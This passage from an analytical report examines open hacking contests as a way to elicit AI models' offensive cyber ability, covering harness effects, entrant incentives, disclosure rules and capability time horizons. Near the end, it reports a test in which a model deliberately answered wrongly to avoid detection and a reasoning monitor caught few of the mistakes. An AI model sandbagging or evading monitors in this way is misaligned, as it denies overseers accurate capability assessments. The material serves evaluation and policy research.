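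In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (2008), Terwiesch and Xu showed mathematically that a larger field can benefit the sponsor even though each solver works less, because the greater diversity of solutions can outweigh the lost effort. They also found that the sponsor can reduce the loss by tying the prize to the solution's quality instead of paying the winner a fixed amount.

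In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani used data from 9,661 software contests to test how adding competitors affects results. More competitors reduced effort but made an exceptionally good solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more when it was fairly clear how to solve the problem. When it was highly uncertain which approach would work, adding competitors improved the overall result.

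For AI hacking tests, this theory suggests having few competitors when a challenge needs a familiar technique and a lot of patience, and many when nobody knows what has been holding the model back. The theory fits the existing events only loosely because it assumes that people work for the prize. CAI's developers had put in 500 hours before they won $750, so a few more rivals would hardly have changed how hard they worked.

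### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose seven equally good entrants each have an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks. They will score 10 on average, but the best of the seven will average about 13. With 120 such entrants, the best will average between 15 and 16. An organiser who compared the winner with the average would therefore see a large gap even when all the entrants were equally good.

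Luck affects the ranking more than it affects the evidence about the model. Each of the winner's 13 solves still shows that the model can do that task, but the organiser can't conclude that the winner's harness is the best or that it would solve 13 of the next 20 tasks.

The organiser can correct this by freezing the leading agents, running them on new tasks, and using only the second score to estimate how good they are. In the example, the winner would score about 10 the second time. If it scored 12 or 13 again, most of its lead was probably skill. With 20 new tasks, chance alone moves a score by two or three points either way, and it takes 80 tasks to halve that error as a percentage of the total.

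None of the events included such a rerun, but the two contests in March 2025 were close to one. CAI, Claude Code and React&Plan entered both and finished in the same order each time. Three equally skilled agents would repeat their order by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking reflected skill.

Ranks also depend on luck unrelated to hacking. Claude started AI vs. Humans 32 minutes late because the Anthropic researcher who was supposed to launch it was busy moving into a new apartment. Speed counted towards the ranking, and Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come first among the AI teams if it had started on time. The leaderboard was therefore partly misleading as a ranking of harnesses.

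### What the crowd added at each event

An organiser can measure what a crowd contributes in three ways. Comparing the best entrant with a typical one shows how much the result depends on who does the elicitation. Comparing the best entrant with the organiser's own entry shows what the organiser would have missed by working alone. Comparing the number of challenges solved by at least one entrant with the number solved by the winner shows whether other entrants solved any that the winner did not.

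| Challenges solved | AI vs. Humans (20) | Cyber Apocalypse (62) | NeuroGrid (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI entrant | 19 | 20 | 32 |
| Typical AI entrant | 19 (median) | 4 (median) | about 10 (mean) |
| Organiser's best entry | 19 | 5 | – |
| Union of AI solves | 19 | 20 to 30 | 33 |

Every agent at AI vs. Humans missed the same challenge. All three comparisons are zero, but almost no other result was possible at that event.

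Cyber Apocalypse is the best evidence for asking outsiders, since CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. But CAI was the only outside entrant, so the event shows the value of a second team, not of many teams. Palisade's trouble with remote machines also probably explains part of the gap. Petrov and Volkov don't report how many different challenges the agents solved in total. The number must be between 20, if Palisade's agents solved nothing that CAI missed, and 30, if no two agents solved the same challenge.

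NeuroGrid is the only one of the three with a large number of teams. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* reports that 87 of the 120 active AI teams solved at least one challenge, and that these teams solved 27% of the set on average, or about 10 challenges each. The best team solved 32, and all the AI teams together solved 33. The other 119 teams therefore added one challenge that the winner had missed, while the winner solved about 22 more than the average successful team, which suggests that diversity mainly helped the organiser find the best team.

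The difference between 32 and 33 is small partly because the winner left few challenges unsolved. Even so, there were three challenges that no AI team solved, which would be extremely unlikely under the independent model. If 120 teams each had a 5% chance of solving a challenge, all of them would fail only about 0.2% of the time. Some teams may never have tried those three, but almost every team that did seems to have had practically no chance of solving them.

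The top human team solved all three tasks, so they were not impossible. According to 0ca, two of them involved exploiting compiled programs, and agents may struggle with such tasks because the usual debugger's output fills the model's working memory. If so, the same tool was limiting all the agents, and one team with a better debugger might have achieved more than another hundred similar entrants.

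A sponsor who already knew the best team could have hired it for NeuroGrid and lost only one solve. In hindsight, CAI would have been the obvious choice because it had led the AI entrants at both March events, but the sponsor would have known that only from those contests. An organiser could therefore use one open event to identify strong teams and then commission a few of them for later tests, provided it checks from time to time whether a better team has appeared.

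### One person with several harnesses

One person can reproduce much of a crowd's variety by trying several approaches, as 0ca's fifth-place entry at NeuroGrid shows. 0ca worked through five phases, changing the models, the harness or both each time. The running total of solved challenges rose from 8 to 18, then to 23, 26 and 30, though one of the 30 was still missing one of its five flags. The final total was only about three short of what all the AI teams solved together.

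In the first phase, the BoxPwnr harness ran with a free model, Grok 4.1 Fast, and solved challenges in programming, cryptography, reverse engineering and secure coding. The second phase kept the harness but switched to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight of its ten solves were in areas where the free model had solved nothing, including web hacking, blockchain and forensics. The other three phases each changed the harness, and the last also changed the model.

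The increases don't measure the effect of variety alone, because the remaining challenges also got more time, more attempts and, in the third phase, human guidance. 0ca finished fifth out of 120, so the entry shows what a skilled and persistent person can do, and other single testers might not have done as well. A developer's evaluation team should be able to match 0ca's result, since the team has more money and can run every combination at once.

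0ca's entry was slow because it tried the approaches mostly one after another. In their account of NeuroGrid, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that CAI took 64 minutes to reach a score that took 0ca more than 24 hours. When CAI estimated that its main model's uncertainty had passed a threshold, it handed the work to a different model for a few steps. It based this estimate partly on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. So the winning team and the fifth-placed team each mixed several models without needing other entrants.

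### Whether newer models depend less on the harness

Any entrant can buy access to the same leading models, so an open event depends largely on differences between harnesses. If newer models perform equally well in any reasonable harness, those differences will matter less and a crowd will find less. Researchers in the field have gradually replaced complex harnesses with simpler ones and better models, and *Cochise* (2026), which describes a harness for automated break-in tests, asks whether special security harnesses are only a temporary need. GPT-5 has also finished high in human contests with little more than a pasted prompt, which suggests that newer models depend less on the harness.

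Some evidence from software engineering is consistent with this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on a set of bug-fixing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored from 34% to 54% depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, the range was only 73% to 78%. The newer range may be narrower partly because it covers fewer harnesses and the scores are closer to the maximum.

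METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses. Neither product gave a statistically significant improvement, although Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned them for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resampled comparisons. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

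METR's own harnesses were already good, however, and a poor match between model and harness can still lower scores sharply. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which testers moved models from a specialized coding harness to a general one. GPT-5's score on coding tasks fell from 46% to 12%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 68% to 34%. An in-house team that used only the general harness would have reported about a quarter of the score GPT-5 achieved with the specialized one.

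Stronger models also don't always depend less on the harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. He had predicted that the more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness, but the results contradicted this. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, more than for any other model. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

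Whether the gap shrinks seems to depend on the type of task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal harness with a full-featured one, OpenCode, using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On bug fixing, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. But when the models had to write whole programs from scratch, only the newest ones consistently benefited from OpenCode, which raised the strongest Qwen model's score from 43 to 52 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models need less help with bug fixing because developers may have trained them heavily on it, given how much attention the industry pays to it.

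If the same holds for hacking, harness design will matter less over time on ordinary CTF challenges, which models have seen in large numbers, but will keep mattering on unfamiliar targets such as hardened networks. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The closest test is *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark from the cloud security company Wiz, which runs the same models in several harnesses on offensive security tasks and counts the best of three runs. The table shows its results for web hacking CTFs, converted from percentages to challenges solved out of 31.

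| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | OpenCode | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 12 | 13 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 13 | 3 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did equally well in almost every harness, so a crowd of entrants using these harnesses would have learned little more about it than a single tester. For the other three models, the choice of harness made a very large difference. Some of the low scores probably come from technical faults. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved only two challenges in Google's own harness, where the older Gemini 3 Flash had solved 11. But a faulty harness hides ability as much as a badly designed one does, and a second harness would have exposed the fault.

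Opus 4.6's scores varied more between harnesses on other types of task. At finding known kinds of flaw in source code, it scored 49% in Claude Code, 15% in OpenCode and 12% in Gemini CLI. A tester who had checked only the web challenges would have wrongly concluded that the harness didn't matter for this model.

Scores on individual tasks can also differ when average scores are similar. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 16 engineering design tasks, both in their developers' own harnesses and in a minimal one. The overall scores changed little compared with the scores on individual tasks. In the minimal harness, Sonnet did better on eight tasks and worse on five, while GPT-6.1 Sol did better on four and worse on eleven. If those differences are real, using both harnesses would reveal more ability than using either one. But each task was run only once, so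 many of the differences could be chance.

A harness can help one model and harm another. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds harnesses for defensive security work. One harness it built for a small model lowered the success rate of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 12 points but raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5 points. A harness built for Gemma raised Gemma's success rate by 32 points. An evaluator who uses one harness for every model may therefore underestimate some models much more than others.

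Building a harness this way took only a few hundred practice runs. If the method also works for offensive tasks, a developer could produce many different harnesses without running a contest. The system would still search only among the designs and tools its builders allowed, so an outside team could find an approach it never tried.

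## Who enters, who publishes and who stays silent

An outside team can find an approach that a developer missed, but this helps nobody else unless the team enters the competition. Palisade expected security start-ups to enter AI vs. Humans for the publicity. Petrov and Volkov recorded whom they invited and who came:

| Type of team | Invited | Accepted | Applied uninvited | Teams named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
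| Offensive-security AI start-ups | 9 | 0 | 1 | CAI |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 | Cyagent |
| Frontier developers | 2 | 1 | 0 | FCT |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 | imperturbable, Project S1ngularity |

Most of the nine start-ups never replied, so Petrov and Volkov had to guess at their reasons and suggest that some serve particular customers and don't need to prove themselves in public, while others earn credibility elsewhere, such as by ranking high in bug bounty programmes. The prize may also have been too small. Nine is a small sample, and if each start-up had a 28% chance of accepting, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did.

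These numbers are evidence against the idea that a modest prize draws out the strongest methods. The evidence for open registration is more favorable, since three of the five outside teams entered without an invitation, including two of the strongest, CAI and imperturbable.

The missing start-ups could hardly have changed the result at AI vs. Humans, because the challenges were so easy, but they might have done so at Cyber Apocalypse. NeuroGrid drew many more teams, but the companies with the best private harnesses may not have been among them. Like an in-house score, the best score at an open event is therefore a lower bound on latent capability.

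### Reasons to enter and reasons to stay away

A company with an excellent harness has a good chance of winning, but it has the most to lose if rivals learn how the harness works. How much it would lose depends on what it sells. Alias Robotics offers its harness, the CAI framework, as open source and sells subscriptions to its model alias1, so publicity for the harness can bring in customers for the model. XBOW sells its harness as part of a platform. It published its GPT-5 results but kept the harness private.

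Individuals usually have less to protect and more to gain from being known. 0ca published detailed records from NeuroGrid. The builder of imperturbable told Palisade which prompt changes had mattered: stopping the model from guessing flags, making it inspect a task before choosing a strategy, and recommending tools that are easier for language models to use. But Petrov and Volkov describe the designs of only two of the five outside agents, imperturbable and CAI, so a public leaderboard does not by itself make methods public.

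A developer that enters under a neutral name, as FCT's developer did, can see the result before deciding whether to claim it. Anthropic later published an account of its competition entries. If developers claim good results more readily than bad ones, the public record will make their entries look stronger than they were.

Criminals and state hacking groups have little reason to enter. A prize is small compared with the proceeds of a successful attack, and entering could expose their methods. So a contest among hobbyists, researchers and a few companies is poor evidence of what a state agency could get from the same model with a year of work. Developers' thresholds have a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, observes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies mostly consider how AI might help low-skilled attackers.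 They generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although such groups may be able to do the most harm.

Organisers have interests too. Petrov and Volkov recommend AI tracks to the organisers of hacking contests as a way to attract participants and media attention. Hack The Box sells training, and it can use a surprising AI victory or a narrow human one to promote its courses. It has less commercial reason to pay for a rerun that checks whether the winner was lucky. Palisade organised AI vs. Humans, entered two agents and then wrote the paper judging whether the format had worked.

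### Alias Robotics on its own results

Alias Robotics is a useful case for judging how far to trust an entrant's own account. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who work there, wrote a paper on the 2025 contests that lists CAI's final ranks beside its peak ranks and discloses when they paused CAI, but their summaries of the same results are much less careful.

They write that CAI achieved "Rank 1" at Dragos OT, a contest on industrial control systems. CAI led in the seventh and eighth hours, but the team paused it halfway through the 48-hour event and it finished sixth. They also write that CAI consistently solved challenges 37% faster than elite human teams. That figure comes from Dragos alone, and compares CAI's rate of scoring up to 10,000 points with the average of five human teams. One of the five took over 20 hours to reach 10,000 points, while the others took between five and a half and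 seven and a half hours. Without the slow team, CAI's speed advantage falls to 18%. CAI was 3%, or about ten minutes, faster than the fastest human team.

Another claim, that CAI was 20 times faster than human teams at NeuroGrid, seems to be a mistake. The comparison uses the slower time of 0ca, who was running AI agents, but the paper later attributes that time to human teams.

The paper also credits alias1 with CAI's success in all five contests. However, *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) dates alias1 to October 2025, seven months after the first two contests. CAI may have used an early version in March, but the March results may not show what the subscription model can do.

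The 2026 paper gives CAI's correct final rank at Dragos but repeats the 37% claim. It cites the contest wins as validation of CAI and promotes a newer model, alias2, which solved 25 of 33 Cybench challenges, compared with 14 for alias1. Its abstract says CAI worked at 3,600 times human speed, but its tables show that CAI was 11 times as fast overall and slower than people at cryptography and at exploiting compiled programs.

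None of this casts doubt on the 41 flags CAI captured at NeuroGrid or its $50,000 prize, because Hack The Box kept the score. An organiser's scoreboard is more reliable than a company's private benchmark, but it doesn't confirm the winner's explanation of how it captured the flags.

### When a developer finds a dangerous ability

Developers have reasons both to look hard for hacking ability and not to. A finding that a model has crossed a risk threshold can delay its release and commit the company to expensive safeguards, but it can also advertise the model's strength.

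OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra had both effects. On 7 August 2026, the day after deciding it could not rule out the Critical level, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

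On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the classification and said it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company now monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost". The card also describes Astra as the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed.

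The episode shows that a developer will sometimes publish a finding that costs it money. It is weaker evidence that developers search hard enough when they are unsure what they will find. Astra's results were so strong that an ordinary effort would have revealed a large jump, and outside evaluators were likely to notice it too. Developers are most tempted to stop early when a model scores just below a threshold and a few more weeks of elicitation might push it over. A company in that position can publish an accurate score, call it a lower bound and release the model on schedule.

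The opposite bias is also possible. A developer that wants to look ahead of its rivals may be quick to announce a dangerous ability, especially if the delay turns out to be short, as it did with Astra. In either case, an outsider needs to know how the developer tested the model as well as which level it chose.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. The statute (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, on Public.Law) does not mention elicitation, so a developer can comply without disclosing its token budget, number of attempts or the tools in its harness.

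SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exemption would probably cover a developer that reported a low score from a mediocre harness, particularly if it called the score a lower bound. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The lower figure is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without independent verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only against egregious violations.

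New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted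 copy of the report.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. If the developer commits in its framework to at least ten attempts per task with a budget of 100 million tokens, the auditor can check whether it did that, but a commitment only to "appropriate testing" leaves little to check. A developer that wants an easy audit therefore has a reason to keep its framework vague.

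Of these regimes, only the European Union's addresses elicitation directly. The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models has an appendix that requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods must minimize under-elicitation and match what likely attackers could do. The code's examples include changing the computing budget, tools, prompts and harness, and training the model further.

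| Rules | Outside check | Elicitation effort |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer reports any outside involvement | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same reporting duties as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Covered only if the developer's framework covers it |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators, with exemptions | State-of-the-art methods required |

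The EU code also has gaps. It is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories can skip independent evaluation if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU's disclosures go to regulators, while California's reports are public. The EU code has the strongest rule on elicitation, but outsiders may never see the evidence it produces.

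There is also no agreed meaning of "state of the art". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers' elicitation methods are not standardised, which makes their results hard to compare. Open events could help regulators, because if an outside team used well-known techniques to get far better results from a model than its developer had, the developer would struggle to argue that its own methods were state of the art.

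The code also requires signatories to guard against the model deceiving them during testing. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers told GPT-6 Astra to answer some questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the test does not show that it would underperform without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch deliberate underperformance reliably, and a larger token budget would not necessarily expose it.

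### Does publishing a harness help attackers?

Anyone who can use a model can combine it with a published harness. A method that reveals hidden hacking ability in a contest may therefore give the same ability to a criminal who could not have built the harness. This is a serious objection to requiring winners to publish, and it applies most strongly to the most informative results. A harness that doubles the success rate on difficult targets is useful to both evaluators and attackers, while one that does no better than an off-the-shelf agent teaches evaluators little and gives attackers almost nothing.

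Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reply that sophisticated attackers already have substantial resources, so wider access to these tools mainly helps defenders who lack them. That may be true of state agencies, but most developers' thresholds concern low-skilled attackers, who would gain the most from a ready-made harness. Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in wide access.

A contest organiser can publish part of a result and withhold the rest. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra broke 10 of 22 targets in an internal test but omits the names of the affected software, because all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. An organiser could publish the score, the model's name, the token budget and the number of attempts, and give the harness only to the model's developer and a public institute such as AISI. Readers would learn that the ability exists and roughly how much compute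 it takes to elicit.

This separation has limits. Attackers who see a surprising score learn that a better method exists and is worth looking for. Outsiders also can't check a result they can't reproduce, so somebody they trust has to check it for them. Delaying publication, the usual practice with software flaws, works less well for a harness. A software company can fix a flaw during the delay, and the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

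### What a prize can require in return

The choice of disclosure rule affects who enters. Suppose a company would lose $30,000 if its methods became public, and has a one-in-five chance of winning. Ignoring its other costs and any publicity, it will enter a contest in which every entrant must publish only if

*pV* > *L*

where *p* is its chance of winning, *V* is the prize and *L* is the loss from disclosure. The prize would have to exceed $150,000. If only the winner must publish, the company suffers the loss only when it collects the prize, so anything above $30,000 is enough. If every entrant must instead show its methods to the organiser in confidence, and the company puts the risk of a leak at $5,000, the prize has to exceed $25,000.

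Full public logs are the most useful for research, but they reveal much of the method because they contain the prompts and commands that the harness produced. Keeping the harness secret may therefore protect very little if the logs are published. The logs would also contain solutions to the challenges, which could end up in the training data of later models and make the challenges useless for testing those models. DARPA did get its finalists to release their systems, but it paid them millions of dollars, and the systems were mainly defensive.

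Secretive companies can enter a competition most easily if it requires only a score. If the organiser verifies that score on its own machines, it can be enough for a release decision, because a developer that learns its model can break into a hardened network can strengthen its safeguards before knowing exactly how the model did it. But the developer would not know how to improve its own harness, and could miss the same ability in its next model.

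Private disclosure keeps most of the information, provided entrants trust whoever receives it. They may not trust a developer that sells its own agents, such as Anthropic with Claude Code or OpenAI with Codex, because it could copy a good idea into its product. The contest's terms could let the developer use the method only for evaluation, or let only the organiser and a public institute see it.

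Organisers could also adopt California's rule for redactions. A developer that removes material from a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An entrant could publish its logs under the same rule and give the organiser the full version, in case someone later disputes the result.

A sponsor could also split the prize in two. One part would pay for a verified score, with the logs kept confidential, and the other would go to any winner willing to publish its method, once the organiser had checked that publication was safe. Companies that did not want to publish could still enter, and the sponsor would get a rough idea of how much they valued secrecy from their refusal of the second payment.

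## Comparing and repeating results from different events

A verified score describes one agent under one set of conditions. Two scores show a difference between models only if both come from the same challenges, with the same harness, token budget, number of attempts and amount of human help. Comparing ranks also requires the same rival teams. Hardly any two published results meet these requirements.

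Small details can affect comparisons between results. One model name may cover several versions, such as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Scores also depend on the unit counted. At NeuroGrid, where some challenges had several flags, CAI captured 41 of 45 flags (91%) but solved 32 of 36 challenges (89%). Published counts sometimes disagree. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives three of ten. AISI may have repeated the test or corrected the number, but a reader can't tell which.

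### Live events and private test sets

Nobody could hold AI vs. Humans again to see where Claude would have placed without its late start. Anthropic nevertheless counts the time pressure as an advantage, because a few days are too short to improve a model, so a contest gives an accurate snapshot of what the model can do and how well the staff can elicit it. The challenges are also new to the model.

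That last advantage soon disappears. Organisers often publish solutions after the contest, as those at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, do (Include Security, *CTFs in the AI Era*, 2026). Later models may see those solutions in training or look them up. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) reports several cases of models searching the web for solutions to old CTF challenges. An organiser can give the same challenges to a new agent, but its rank would mean little without the original rivals competing under the original conditions.

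A private test set has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. AISI can give every new model the same tasks with the same token budget, so differences in the results mostly reflect the models. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, so they depend on the evaluator to find and report its own mistakes, as AISI did with the misconfigured router on Zero Energy. Peters could inspect the tasks in the public benchmarks he worked with, and he found some that were impossible to solve.

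### Three accounts of AI vs. Humans

CAI, the best agent at AI vs. Humans, finished 20th. Petrov and Volkov put it in the top 5% of the 403 teams that registered and the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. The 13% is a better measure of hacking ability, because 245 of the registered teams solved nothing and many of them may never have played. The number of teams that attempted a challenge would be a better denominator than either, because it includes those that tried and failed. Help Net Security gives that number for NeuroGrid, where 958 of 1,337 registered human teams made an attempt.

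The choice of which teams to count matters just as much at other events. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI's 859th place was in the top 10.6% of the 8,129 registered teams, but the top 21.5% of the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge. Anthropic reports that Claude finished in the top 3% at picoCTF 2025, a contest aimed at high-school students. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it was in the top 5%.

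The three published accounts of AI vs. Humans also disagree about who took part:

| Account | AI entries | AI entries with 19 solves | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | 7 agents from 6 teams | 4 | 158 with a solve (152 human, 6 AI) |
| Hack The Box | 8 | 5 | 150 active human teams |
| Anthropic | 8 | – | 161 overall |

One missing entry would explain most of these discrepancies. If an eighth AI entry also solved 19 challenges, Hack The Box's counts of eight and five would both be right. Anthropic places Claude fourth among the AI teams, but Petrov and Volkov's list puts FCT third, and FCT has the same 30th place and 19 solves as Claude. The missing entry would explain this difference too if it finished between 22nd and 29th.

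The human counts fit this explanation too. Hack The Box reported 150 human teams and eight AI entries, while Petrov and Volkov reported 152 human teams and six AI entries, so both totals are 158. The two extra AI entries in Hack The Box's count would be Palisade's second agent and the unlisted one. The match could be a coincidence, because the 150 may be rounded. The eighth entry's name also does not appear in any of the accounts.

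Two discrepancies remain. Anthropic gives a total of 161 teams rather than 158 and doesn't define which teams it counted. It also calculates that Claude would have finished 22nd, and first among the AI teams, if it had started on time. But Claude couldn't have been the first AI team in 22nd place on the leaderboard that Petrov and Volkov published, because CAI, another AI team, was 20th. Hack The Box's article makes a smaller error by describing all 403 registered teams as human.

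### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A time horizon avoids ranks by comparing an AI with the time people need for a task. METR developed the method for software engineering. Researchers plot the AI's success on each task against human working time and fit a curve such as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵃ)

where *P*(*t*) is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes people time *t*, and *a* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

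For Cyber Apocalypse, Petrov and Volkov used Hack The Box's measure of human time. The clock starts when a player first downloads a challenge's files or starts its machine, and stops when the player submits the flag. They reached their estimate of about one hour by comparing the median player's time for each challenge with the AI results.

This clock keeps running while a player eats, sleeps or works on something else. If a player downloads a challenge at ten o'clock, works on it for 20 minutes, switches to another and returns to submit the flag at eleven, the recorded time is one hour. If players had worked for only half the recorded time on every challenge, the true horizon would be 30 minutes rather than an hour. The overstatement is probably worse for hard challenges, which players may leave overnight in a five-day contest.

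Other errors push the estimate down. Teammates may share a challenge, so an hour on the clock can represent several person-hours of work. Only players who found the flag have a recorded time, which makes hard challenges look quicker than they would be for most people. CAI's early pause and Palisade's trouble with remote machines also caused AI failures that had little to do with how long the challenges took people. Nobody has measured these errors, so the one-hour figure is a rough estimate.

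It is also unclear which participants the one-hour figure describes. Petrov and Volkov write about a median participant, but the caption of their main graph refers to the top 1% of human teams. They probably took the median within that group. They tried other cut-offs and found that the estimates kept "a similar order of magnitude", which still allows them to differ several-fold.

Peters found a horizon of only six minutes for the best models in July 2025. One of his five task sets was Cybench, where the human time for each task is the time the fastest team took, which Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) calls the first solve time. He also used these times as reference points to estimate human times for two other sets of CTF tasks. The fastest team can be far quicker than the median. On Empties, one of the challenges that GPT-5 solved, the median human time was about 14 times the fastest.

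The choice of people could therefore explain the whole tenfold gap between Peters and Palisade. Peters agreed with a commenter that it might be a significant factor. But he gave each model a single attempt with at most 25 tool calls on the CTF tasks, which would also have lowered the horizon.

| Estimate | Whose time | Success rate | Limit on the AI | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov, March 2025 | Median player, first access to flag | 50% | CAI paused after three hours | About 1 hour |
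| Peters, July 2025 | Fastest teams, and estimates based on them | 50% | One attempt, 15 to 25 tool calls on CTF tasks | 6 minutes |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Ten security professionals | 50% | 2 million tokens | About 3 hours |
| AISI, 2026 | Experts, timed or estimated | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | About 2 hours |
| AISI, 2026 | Experts, timed or estimated | 80% | 50 million tokens | About 14 hours |

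The figure from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, refers to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex and comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

AISI reports a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, which is shorter than its 50% horizon. On the curve above with *a* = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so AISI's two-hour figure would correspond to a 50% horizon of eight hours. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more.

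AISI deliberately capped the token budget at a low 2.5 million. Without the cap, the latest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about two hours to 14. When AISI described the task suite in May 2026, its longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

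The token budget matters so much because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI found that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so the measured time horizon partly reflects the cap.

The apparent speed of progress also changes with the token budget. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon AISI measured doubled every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days at 50 million. AISI recommends publishing a curve of results across budgets instead of one number. That would help evaluators compare AI systems, but the curve would still depend on which people's task times they used.

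### Human teams that use AI

Ranks and time horizons can be compared across years only if human results mean roughly the same thing each year, and by 2026 they no longer did. At the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box's yearly contest for companies' security teams, agent accounts appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75. Hack The Box's report *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 such accounts across 54 teams.

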